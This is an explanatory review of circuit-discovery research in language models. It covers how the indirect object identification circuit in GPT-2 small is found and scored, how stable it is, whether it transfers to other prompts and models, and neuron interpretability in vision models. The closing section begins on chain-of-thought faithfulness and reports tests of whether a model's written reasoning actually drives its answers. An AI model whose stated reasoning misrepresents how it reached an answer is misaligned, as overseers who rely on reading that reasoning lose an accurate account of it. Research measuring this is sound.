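The best test case is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, because researchers have studied it more than any other circuit in a language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. GPT-2 small gets about 99% of such two-person prompts right.

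### Finding and scoring the circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The MLP blocks process each position in the text separately. Each component can take the outputs of earlier ones as input, and researchers call these connections edges. The network as usually drawn has 32,491 edges, and a circuit is a subset of them.

Researchers test whether an edge matters with activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. They first run the original prompt and store all the internal activity. They then do the same with a corrupted prompt, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has no correct answer because no name is repeated. Finally, they run the original prompt again but replace the signal on one edge with that edge's signal from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrinks, that edge carried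 information the model was using.

Testing every edge this way takes two runs per edge per prompt, or about 39 million runs for 600 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the gradient (the output's sensitivity to the signal) by the difference between the original and corrupted signals. This works badly when the output responds unevenly, for example when it hardly changes at first and then changes sharply. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient at several points between the original and the corrupted prompt. Researchers then average each edge's score over all prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

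They score the resulting circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use this common formula:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. With invented numbers, if $m$ is 3.0 for the full model, 2.4 for the circuit and 0.6 for the fully ablated model, the faithfulness is (2.4 − 0.6) / (3.0 − 0.6), or 0.75. The score can exceed 1 if $m$ is larger for the circuit than for the full model, and it can also be negative.

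Circuit faithfulness is narrower than faithfulness in general. A high score shows that the circuit can reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated, but not necessarily that the intact model produces it that way.

### What the ablation leaves in place

Researchers can ablate the rest of the network in many ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They differed in:

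- the size of the units, such as layers, attention heads or single neurons;
- whether the researchers ablated components, edges or whole paths from input to output;
- the replacement, which could be zeros, noise, average activity over many prompts, or activity from one other prompt;
- whether they ablated every position in the text or only some;
- whether they removed information from a run on the original prompt or restored it to a run on a corrupted one;
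- whether they intervened on the circuit or on everything outside it.

A circuit's score can depend on what replaces the components left out of it. Suppose one component signals that the next word should be a name. That signal is the same for every IOI prompt, so replacing it with its average leaves it intact, and a circuit without this component still scores well. Replacing it with zeros deletes the signal, and the same circuit may fail because it now has to predict that a name comes next, as well as which of the two names it is.

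Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit and other published circuits, and found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the analysis. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

A related choice is how many connections to keep. Wang and colleagues, who mapped the IOI circuit by hand in 2023, described it in terms of specific connections but tested it by ablating whole attention heads. Keeping a head intact also keeps connections that are not part of the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues found that, in Pythia models on a copying task, keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

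A faithfulness score that shifts with the method could still be useful if it ranked better circuits above worse ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They started from the published IOI circuit, which has 963 edges in their representation, and made variants of the same size by swapping some of its edges for others. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, and counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model on another 100. A pair of circuits is misranked when the one with the higher faithfulness score matches the full model's answers less often.

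| Replacement for ablated signals | Published circuit against variants: pairs misranked | Variants against each other: pairs misranked | Average loss of answers in misranked pairs of variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from other prompts | 4.4% | 6.1% | 2.8 points |
| Average activity | 33.9% | 24.7% | 6.3 points |
| Zeros | 3.9% | 19.5% | 15.0 points |

Wang and colleagues used average activity as the replacement, which here favoured the worse circuit in about a third of the comparisons with the published circuit. But Geng and colleagues always used activity from other prompts as the replacement when they counted answers. The higher rates in the lower two rows therefore partly reflect differences between the replacements, and they don't show which replacement is right. The first row does not have this problem, and there the score usually favoured the better circuit.

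It did worse on circuits that search algorithms had produced. Across IOI and three other tasks, it misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm, when the ablated activity was replaced with activity from other prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the ablation, because the remaining components receive inputs they would never get in the intact model. When they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 misranked pairs, 96 were then ranked correctly. Because they had selected these pairs, the result supports their explanation but doesn't show how often it applies.

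### Repeating the search on new data

The studies above hold a circuit fixed and vary the test, whereas Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for the circuit. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, which should come with a measure of its uncertainty.

To compare two circuits they use the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

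$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 20 edges that share 16 have 24 different edges between them, so the index is 16 / 24, or 0.67.

The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples from their prompts, choosing at random with replacement, so some prompts occur several times in a sample and others not at all. They ran EAP-IG on each sample and compared every pair of the resulting circuits. They also repeated the search on new datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts. The results for GPT-2 small on IOI are below, where the error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

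| Data for each search | Mean Jaccard index | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.67 | 11% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.88 | 3% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.89 | 1% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The IOI circuit doesn't meet this standard, although it would if the same threshold were applied to new datasets or paraphrases. Anyone who keeps adding samples until the mean passes 0.8 needs a sequential confidence interval, which allows for repeated checking.

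That gap is odd, because a bootstrap imitates new data when none is available. The two procedures may differ in another way, such as the number of distinct prompts, since a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original ones. Until someone explains the gap, the bootstrap figure of 0.67 is weak evidence that the circuit would change on fresh prompts, because the searches on fresh prompts mostly agreed.

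A high stability index is not enough either. On subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, every bootstrap sample gave the same circuit for GPT-2 small, so the index was a perfect 1.00. But with the same search settings, that circuit had only one edge. A stability threshold therefore makes sense only alongside the circuit's size and faithfulness.

Some of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge exactly, without gradients, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. An edge that matters a lot for one pair of names may matter much less for another. EAP's estimates varied even more, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean.

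The search settings changed the IOI circuit more than the choice of prompts did. The next table compares circuits from different settings with the median circuit, which has 20 edges. The number of shared edges follows from the circuit sizes and the index.

| Search method | Edges | Shared with median circuit | Jaccard index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, standard settings | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 11% |
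| EAP-IG, average activity as replacement | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 12% |
| EAP-IG, separate average for each position | 21 | 18 | 0.78 | 14% |
| Gradient at the two end points only | 19 | 16 | 0.70 | 11% |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 0.39 | 10% |
| EAP-IG, averaged between internal activations | 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 10% |

The circuits in the first and last rows share only one edge, yet each gives the full model's answer on about 90% of prompts, so we can't use the error to choose between them. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size. For a circuit of 5 edges and a circuit of 20, it can't exceed 0.25.

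Méloux and colleagues also found that the circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the corruption. They corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each word, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and the circuits' overlap was most erratic at around 0.2. They recommend trying a range of strengths and reporting how the circuit changes.

Even so, the search drew on a small set of edges when Méloux and colleagues varied the data and settings together on another task, completing a year with a later one. Across 330 circuits from GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, and the most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits. They acknowledge that their index counts every edge equally and could therefore hide a stable core of edges when the others change.

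### Scoring the circuit on other kinds of prompt

Rai and colleagues asked whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. They wrote seven versions of IOI, including these:

- two people, with the names in either order;
- the repeated name always first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to";
- an extra sentence in the middle, such as "Mary was talking on the phone";
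- a passive ending, "John was given drink by";
- letters for names, as in "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person".

For each version, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping 5% of the model's edges (about 1,600). They then scored each circuit on 200 test prompts from every version. The table shows the faithfulness of five of the GPT-2 small circuits, with a row for each circuit and a column for each set of test prompts.

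| Found on | Two people | Repeated name first | Extra sentence | Passive | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | **0.73** | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Repeated name first | 0.85 | **0.85** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Extra sentence | 0.55 | 0.56 | **0.56** | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Passive | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.37 | **0.52** | 0.58 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.59 | **0.83** |

Rai and colleagues compared each circuit found on another version with the one found on the test version itself, whose score is in bold. They counted a failure when the circuit from the other version scored lower by more than the variation they would expect from the choice of test prompts, which was between 3 and 10 points for GPT-2 small. They compared seven pairs of versions, with the two versions in each pair differing in one respect. In six pairs, one circuit worked on the other version but not the reverse.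 In the seventh, between names and letters, both circuits failed.

They regard failure in both directions as the strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. One-way failure is more ambiguous, and the table suggests that a circuit can fail on other prompts because it is a poor circuit, not because the mechanisms differ. The circuit found on prompts with the repeated name first scores 0.89 on prompts with an extra sentence, whereas the circuit found on the extra-sentence prompts scores 0.56. The first circuit also scores higher on passive prompts, at 0.85 compared with 0.52 for the circuit found on them. EAP-IG evidently did not find the best circuit of that size for either of these versions.

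Rai and colleagues also searched for IOI circuits with a slower method that ablates each edge directly instead of using gradients, and the results support this explanation. The circuits no longer failed to transfer between two-person prompts and prompts with an extra sentence, with all four scores between 0.92 and 0.95. They still failed to transfer between names and letters. On letters, the name circuit scored 0.62 and the letter circuit 0.90. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.65 and the name circuit 0.94.

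Circuits found on letter prompts also overlap less with those found on name prompts. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same version have a Jaccard index of 0.58, so chance differences in the prompts are enough to lower the overlap to roughly that level. In GPT-2 small, the average index was 0.54 between versions that differ in complexity and 0.57 between versions that differ in sentence structure, but only 0.30 between names and letters. Difficulty can't explain the lower overlap, because GPT-2 small answers 99.8% of the letter prompts correctly.

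Even a circuit that works on every version may contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts with an equal number from a task in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The circuit found on the list task scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than ablating everything, and the IOI circuit scored only 0.24 on the lists. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.63 on both, as good as the separate circuits on their own tasks. Of its edges, 98% came from at least one of the two separate circuits, but its high score did not show that it combined two mechanisms.

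They suggest grouping prompts on which the same edges receive high scores, then finding a circuit for each group. This separated names from letters in GPT-2 small. But across all the models and tasks they studied, the grouping was not consistently more informative than a random split for pairs of versions that failed in only one direction.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems reach decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same software would file compatible accounts. He varied seven choices in combination: the search method, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation measure, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. He took every setting from a published implementation and registered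 the plan in advance. After one search method failed to run, 15,840 combinations remained, all for IOI in GPT-2 small.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the network the behaviour takes place and how widely it is spread. The most common claim, produced by 41.1% of circuits, was that IOI relies on many components, mostly in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it relies on a few components, mostly in the late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

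Much of this disagreement comes from size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with a circuit of 10,000. About 18% of all pairs combined these two extremes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the claim, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore found real information about where the behaviour takes place, but a second analyst would still often name a different part of the network.

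The choice of evaluation measure had the largest effect on the claims. Holding the measure constant lowered the overall disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, while holding the random sample of prompts constant left it at 73.1%. Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the prompts changes individual edges, but Mahale's result suggests that it rarely changes a broad claim about layers.

The 73.2% figure may overstate the disagreement between careful analysts. No circuit met the threshold in 52.3% of the combinations. These failures depended heavily on the measure, so 52% of the circuits that did meet it came from just one of the four measures. The largest circuits were right on 95% of the prompts, but the smallest were right on only about half, and few researchers would publish a circuit that inaccurate. A fairer test would include only circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well and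 compare those of similar size.

### Different circuits or one mechanism

A finding can still be true despite low overlap if the network has several interchangeable routes to the same result. Makou and colleagues argue this using a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and should continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a fifth condition with a natural mixture. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

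The circuits for rare and common words had some different edges but did not reliably differ in what they did. Edges found only with rare words also improved performance on common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most word-frequency bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance on their own. The computation also still worked when the researchers copied internal activity from a run with rare words into a run with common words. Repeated searches within one band produced different circuits too, which suggests that each search finds one of many equivalent sets of edges.

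A finding of no difference is convincing only if the tests could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. They confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules used different components in six of these networks. Their tests then found differences in both the edges and the function of the circuits.

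The argument is strong for copying words of different frequency, but it does not settle the IOI case. Changing how common a word is leaves the structure of the prompt intact, while replacing "Mary" with "Person Y" changes where the model has to attend and what it has to copy. Makou and colleagues cite a study in which circuits found for individual IOI prompts fell into groups that partly match the sentence templates. Their tests also work at the level of connections between components, so the tests could miss differences in which positions or features the components use.

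Mahale replies directly with a test on IOI. If his circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.015. However, his pool includes many circuits that are right only half the time, and these can fail in unrelated ways even if they are fragments of one mechanism. Among the largest circuits, which are nearly always right, kappa depends on a small number of errors.

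Better evidence would come from circuits of equal size that all reproduce the model's answers well. The two readings predict different results when researchers compare two such circuits, each found on its own kind of prompt:

| Test | If there is one mechanism | If there are two |
|---|---|---|
| Run each circuit on the other's prompts, keeping only its own edges | Both do about as well as the home circuit | Both do clearly worse |
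| Run only the edges they share | Almost the full score on both kinds of prompt | A much lower score on at least one |
| Copy activity from one kind of prompt into a run on the other | The answer changes as the copied information predicts | The answer does not follow the copied information |
| In the full model, ablate the edges found in only one circuit | Similar effects on both kinds of prompt | More harm on that circuit's own prompts |

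Researchers need to use the tests together. A large circuit can pass the first test by containing two mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' mixture shows, so the circuits should be as small as they can be while staying faithful. The last test can miss a real difference if other parts of the network compensate for the ablated edges. Researchers should also repeat the circuit search on several samples of each kind of prompt, because Rai and colleagues' margin of error covers the choice of test prompts but not the chance that a new sample would have produced a better circuit.

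For most versions of IOI in GPT-2 small, the evidence is consistent with the model using one mechanism that the search finds unreliably. The circuits for different versions overlap about as much as circuits found on two halves of the same data, and some of the failures disappear with a more exact method. The model is most likely to use separate mechanisms for names and letters, because each circuit fails on the other kind of prompt with both search methods, and the two circuits share fewer edges. If the shared edges alone could handle both kinds of prompt, that would favour a single mechanism here too.

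## Whether circuits and neurons found in one model recur in others

A circuit describes only the network it was found in, even if it holds up under new prompts and new analysis choices. To apply it to other networks, researchers rely on the universality hypothesis, which is that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. If this is true, researchers can study a small model and expect to find the same parts in the large models that people use. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) points out that if the hypothesis is false, small models may still teach some general principles, but the field should shift towards automated methods that work directly on the models of interest.

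Trott considers the objection that such methods would make universality unimportant, since anyone could run a search on each new model. He replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble one another. The IOI results add a practical reason for this, since searches on a single model can return circuits that share few edges. Finding different circuits in two models is therefore weak evidence that the models work differently.

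### One algorithm in many versions

Chughtai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tasks whose possible solutions mathematicians already know. They trained small networks on groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where doing two reorderings in a row gives a third.

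On the clock, the networks turn each number into a rotation. Doing the rotation for $a$ and then the rotation for $b$ gives the rotation for $a+b$. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by how close it comes to undoing the combined rotation:

$$\text{score}(c)=2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 2 when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The number $k$ sets how far the clock turns for each hour. Fifty-six values of $k$ give different versions of the algorithm, and a network can add the scores from several of them. For other groups, larger matrices can replace the rotations, and each suitable set of matrices, called a representation, gives one version.

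Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler one-layer networks on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found this algorithm in all of them. The networks learned different versions of it from run to run. Six versions are possible for the group of reorderings of five objects. Over 50 runs of the simpler network on this group, two versions were the most common, three were less common and one never appeared. Most runs used two versions, but some used more. The transformers consistently used fewer versions than the simpler networks, although they have more parameters.

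The researchers therefore accept weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, but reject strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits. Someone who had analysed a single run would have identified the algorithm correctly but could not have predicted which versions of it the next run would use.

Even the evidence for the shared algorithm varies between groups. In the simpler networks trained on reorderings of five objects, keeping only the parts that the algorithm predicts lowered the average loss (a measure of prediction error) below that of the full network. In transformers trained on a clock with 118 hours, the same test raised the average loss from almost zero to 0.255. Guessing at random would give about 4.8, so the algorithm still accounts for most of the transformers' performance, but the description of it is incomplete.

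### Five senses of "the same circuit"

Nobody has a list of possible solutions for language models, so it is harder to decide when two circuits are the same. Matching attention heads by label doesn't help, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and head 1 in layer 3 of one model has no special connection with head 1 in layer 3 of another. Trott proposes five senses in which a finding can carry over, and the induction circuit can illustrate them.

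| Sense | Example of a claim about two models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both have a head that marks each word with the word before it. |
| Developmental | The head forms after about 2 billion tokens of training in both. |
| Positional | The head is about halfway through the layers in both. |
| Relational | In both, an induction head in a later layer uses this head's output. |
| Configurational | The weights of the head lie in the same region of the space of possible weights in both. |

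Trott thinks function is probably the only sense in which two circuits strictly need to match to count as the same. He treats matches in the other senses, such as forming at the same time or having the same connections, as additional evidence. Induction heads do well by this standard, since earlier studies found that they match across models in every sense except the configurational one.

### Training runs as a sample

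Two models trained the same way but with different random seeds are about as similar as separately trained models can be. If a finding fails to carry over between them, there is little reason to expect it in another model family. With only one run per model, researchers also cannot tell whether two models differ because of their size or because of chance in training. Seeds are therefore a natural unit to sample, as patients are in a medical trial.

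Trott's results across Pythia seeds support the developmental sense better than the positional one, since the heads he studied formed at a consistent time but in varying layers. He first measured the share of attention that each head gives to the preceding word, then the ratio of that share to the attention a word gives to itself. The timing results were essentially the same with both measures, but the position results were not.

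His very high correlations between growth curves call for some caution, because any two curves that start near zero, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. The range of onset times is more informative. A single curve fitted to all 36 models put the onset between 512 and 2,000 training steps, out of 143,000. Pairs of larger models also developed more similarly than pairs of smaller ones, which would be encouraging for universality if the trend continued beyond 410 million parameters.

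### What stayed constant in Pythia

In an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and up to 154 saved versions of each from a training run of 300 billion tokens. In each version they searched for circuits for four tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a range of years with a later year. They kept the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

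Models of different sizes acquired abilities at similar points in training. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output in IOI, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn sooner. The researchers tested the behaviour of the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters without searching for circuits, and found that they learned IOI at about the same rate as the model with 160 million.

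The algorithm for IOI also stayed the same. In a prompt that mentions Mary once and John twice, one set of heads detects the repeated name. A second set passes this information to the name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues measured the importance of each step as the effect of ablating its heads, divided by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the next step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. It did not change dramatically during training.

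The individual components did change. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model's performance did not drop. Towards the end of training, the main successor head, which raises the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function as a head in another layer gained it. A researcher who ablated the same head at two points in training could reach opposite conclusions about its importance, even though the model still followed the same steps.

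Circuit size also changed during training and between models. The number of components in the circuit correlated with model size at 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for years and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, the correlation of 0.9 is the only one that would pass the usual 5% significance test. Larger models also have more components, so a circuit can contain more of them without taking up a larger share of the network.

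The finding about the algorithm is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Tigges and colleagues tested it only on IOI, and at each stage of training they selected the heads that fit an algorithm they already knew. This is a good way to test whether the algorithm persists when its heads change. But if a step accounts for 50% of the effect, the other half is unexplained, and a second mechanism could grow or shrink within that half without the test revealing it.

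All these models also come from one family, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold outside it. They suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. If so, these models may have learned IOI at similar times because they were all trained on the same text, and a family trained on different text might learn it earlier or later.

Copy-suppression heads affect performance on the IOI task differently in GPT-2 small and Pythia. In GPT-2 small's published IOI circuit, they lower the probability of the correct name and so hurt performance, while in Pythia they lower the probability of the wrong name and help. The heads' function generalises, since they suppress repeated words in both models, but their effect on the answer does not.

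### A syllogism circuit in four families

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for one mechanism in several model families. They started with GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) and prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is "C", but some heads promote "B" by repeating the earlier pattern "A are B". Other heads detect that "B" occurs twice, and a head in layer 11 uses this information to suppress it. Further heads carry information about the letters to the end of the prompt, where "C" overtakes "B". As in IOI, the model gets the answer right partly by suppressing a repeated word. Kim and colleagues note that human experts would apply a rule of inference instead.

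The circuit already had limits within GPT-2 Medium. When the researchers replaced the activity of all other heads with averages, the circuit alone fully restored the model's performance on letters. With words, it restored much of the performance if the premises were true, but not if they were false, as in "All people are blond". Ablating the circuit harmed performance in every case. The model therefore needs these heads for false premises too, but other heads, which may carry knowledge about the world, also affect the answer.

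Kim and colleagues then compared patterns of activity and information flow in other models. They found similar suppression in all sizes of GPT-2, although the flow of information was partly reversed in the smallest, which is poor at the task. They also grouped the models from other families. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model prefers the correct ending over the repeated term.

| Model | Letters | Words, true premises | Words, false premises | Pattern compared with GPT-2 Medium |
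|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | 19% | 2% | 2% | Erratic |
| Pythia, 160M | 0% | 12% | 21% | Erratic |
| Pythia, 410M | 99% | 40% | 51% | Compatible |
| Pythia, 1B | 30% | 31% | 43% | Compatible |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 100% | 81% | 70% | Compatible |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% | Variant |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% | Variant |

The Qwen models also appear to suppress the repeated term, but at the last word of the prompt instead of at the "C" in the second premise. A researcher who ablated activity only at the "C" might therefore conclude that Qwen has no such mechanism.

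Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises well across sufficiently large models. Llama is the best evidence, because it comes from a different developer, shows a compatible pattern and solves every letter prompt. Pythia 1B is much weaker evidence. It has a compatible pattern but prefers the wrong letter on 70% of prompts, which is worse than chance, so a pattern resembling GPT-2 Medium's does not guarantee that the suppression is strong enough to determine the answer. Pythia 1B also does far worse on letters than the smaller Pythia 410M, so size alone does not explain which models can do the task.

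The two models with erratic patterns are the smallest in the table and the least accurate on letters. They may lack the circuit because they are poor at the task, so their results are not evidence that a model can solve syllogisms without it. The Qwen models are more informative because they solve the task in a somewhat different way.

### Six families and two faithfulness scores

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduces CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. They ran EAP-IG on one model from each of six families, for IOI and for completing a range of years. To calculate each circuit's patching score, they replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from a corrupted prompt. For the ablation score, they replaced it with zeros.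 On both scores, 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts.

| Model | IOI: patching | IOI: ablation | Years: patching | Years: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124M | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
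| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2, 2.8B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The search succeeded in every family when judged by patching, but largely failed for Gemma and Llama on IOI when judged by ablation. The two scores can also rank models in opposite orders. On IOI, Gemma scores higher than Phi-2 by patching (1.00 to 0.98) but far lower by ablation (0.24 to 1.00). The type of replacement probably explains much of the gap, because replacing activity with zeros removes the signals that all IOI prompts share, while replacing it with activity from a corrupted prompt keeps them.

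The high patching scores are also easier to achieve than they look. The circuits left out only the 30% of components with the lowest scores, which for Llama meant keeping 371 of 528 attention heads and MLP blocks. A circuit that contains most of the model can reproduce its behaviour without isolating a mechanism. Large circuits also overlap more by chance. Circuits from repeated searches had a mean Jaccard index between 0.80 and 0.92, but two random selections of 70% of the components would score about 0.54. The circuits outperformed random ones of the same size in every case, though only by a factor of 1.2 on IOI in Gemma.

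Even perfect scores in all twelve cases would not show that the same circuit recurs, because Seth and colleagues searched for a new circuit in each model and did not match its components with those of the others. Their results show that one search method runs on six model families and finds components that matter, which is useful for a software library but provides little evidence about universality.

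Another of their experiments shows why a comparison between model families should use the same search method for every family. On IOI in GPT-2 small, six methods gave ablation scores from 0.04 to 1.00, a wider range than EAP-IG gave across the six families. EAP-IG recovered nine of the 15 attention heads in the published circuit. A method called CD-T recovered none of them, yet its circuit scored 0.89 by patching and 1.00 by ablation. Researchers who used EAP-IG on one model and CD-T on another could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

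### Single neurons in larger vision models

Researchers had also hoped that individual neurons would become easier to understand as networks grew. A small network may have to use one neuron for several unrelated features, while a larger one has room to give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using 767 units from nine image classifiers with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. A unit is either a neuron or a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image.

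For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The test measures more than plausibility, because the correct answer depends on how the unit responds. Example images that suggested a convincing but false interpretation would lower the score.

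Participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine models when the examples were natural images, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored slightly below GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model in the study. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85% but showed no relation to these scores. When the examples were artificial images that researchers generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, scores were lower for every model and may have declined as classification accuracy rose.

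The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. In the main test, one of the two new images activated the unit as strongly as possible and the other as weakly as possible. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, scores fell sharply, and with artificial examples they fell almost to chance.

More training data did not make models easier to interpret overall either, in the two architectures that the study includes in versions trained on 1 million and on 400 million images. In both 400-million-image versions, however, interpretability depended strongly on the layer, with later layers easier to understand than early ones. These versions were also trained on a different objective, matching images with captions, so the amount of data may not explain this pattern. Sampling only late layers might have suggested that more data makes neurons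 easier to interpret.

The largest model had about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, which is a modest range by current standards. Zimmermann and colleagues thought it unlikely that larger models would change the findings much, but they were extrapolating from nine models that also differ in design. Their scores also can't show whether the same neurons recur, because two networks could be equally easy to interpret without sharing any features. To test that, researchers would have to show both networks the same images and look for pairs of units that respond alike, then ablate each unit to see whether both affect the output in the same way.

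## Whether larger models rely less on their written reasoning

Studies of language models' written reasoning have reported effects of size in both directions. The best-known claim is that larger models rely less on their chains of thought, so their answers change less often when a researcher removes or alters the reasoning. That claim is based on one company's models and one measure of reliance. In the vision models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, size made no clear difference to how well people could interpret neurons.

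### A peak at 13 billion parameters

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at Anthropic's chat models for post-hoc reasoning, which is reasoning that makes no difference to the answer. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

They began with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. The scores in the last two columns are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where they cut the reasoning or inserted the mistake.

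| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Cutting the reasoning off | Inserting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
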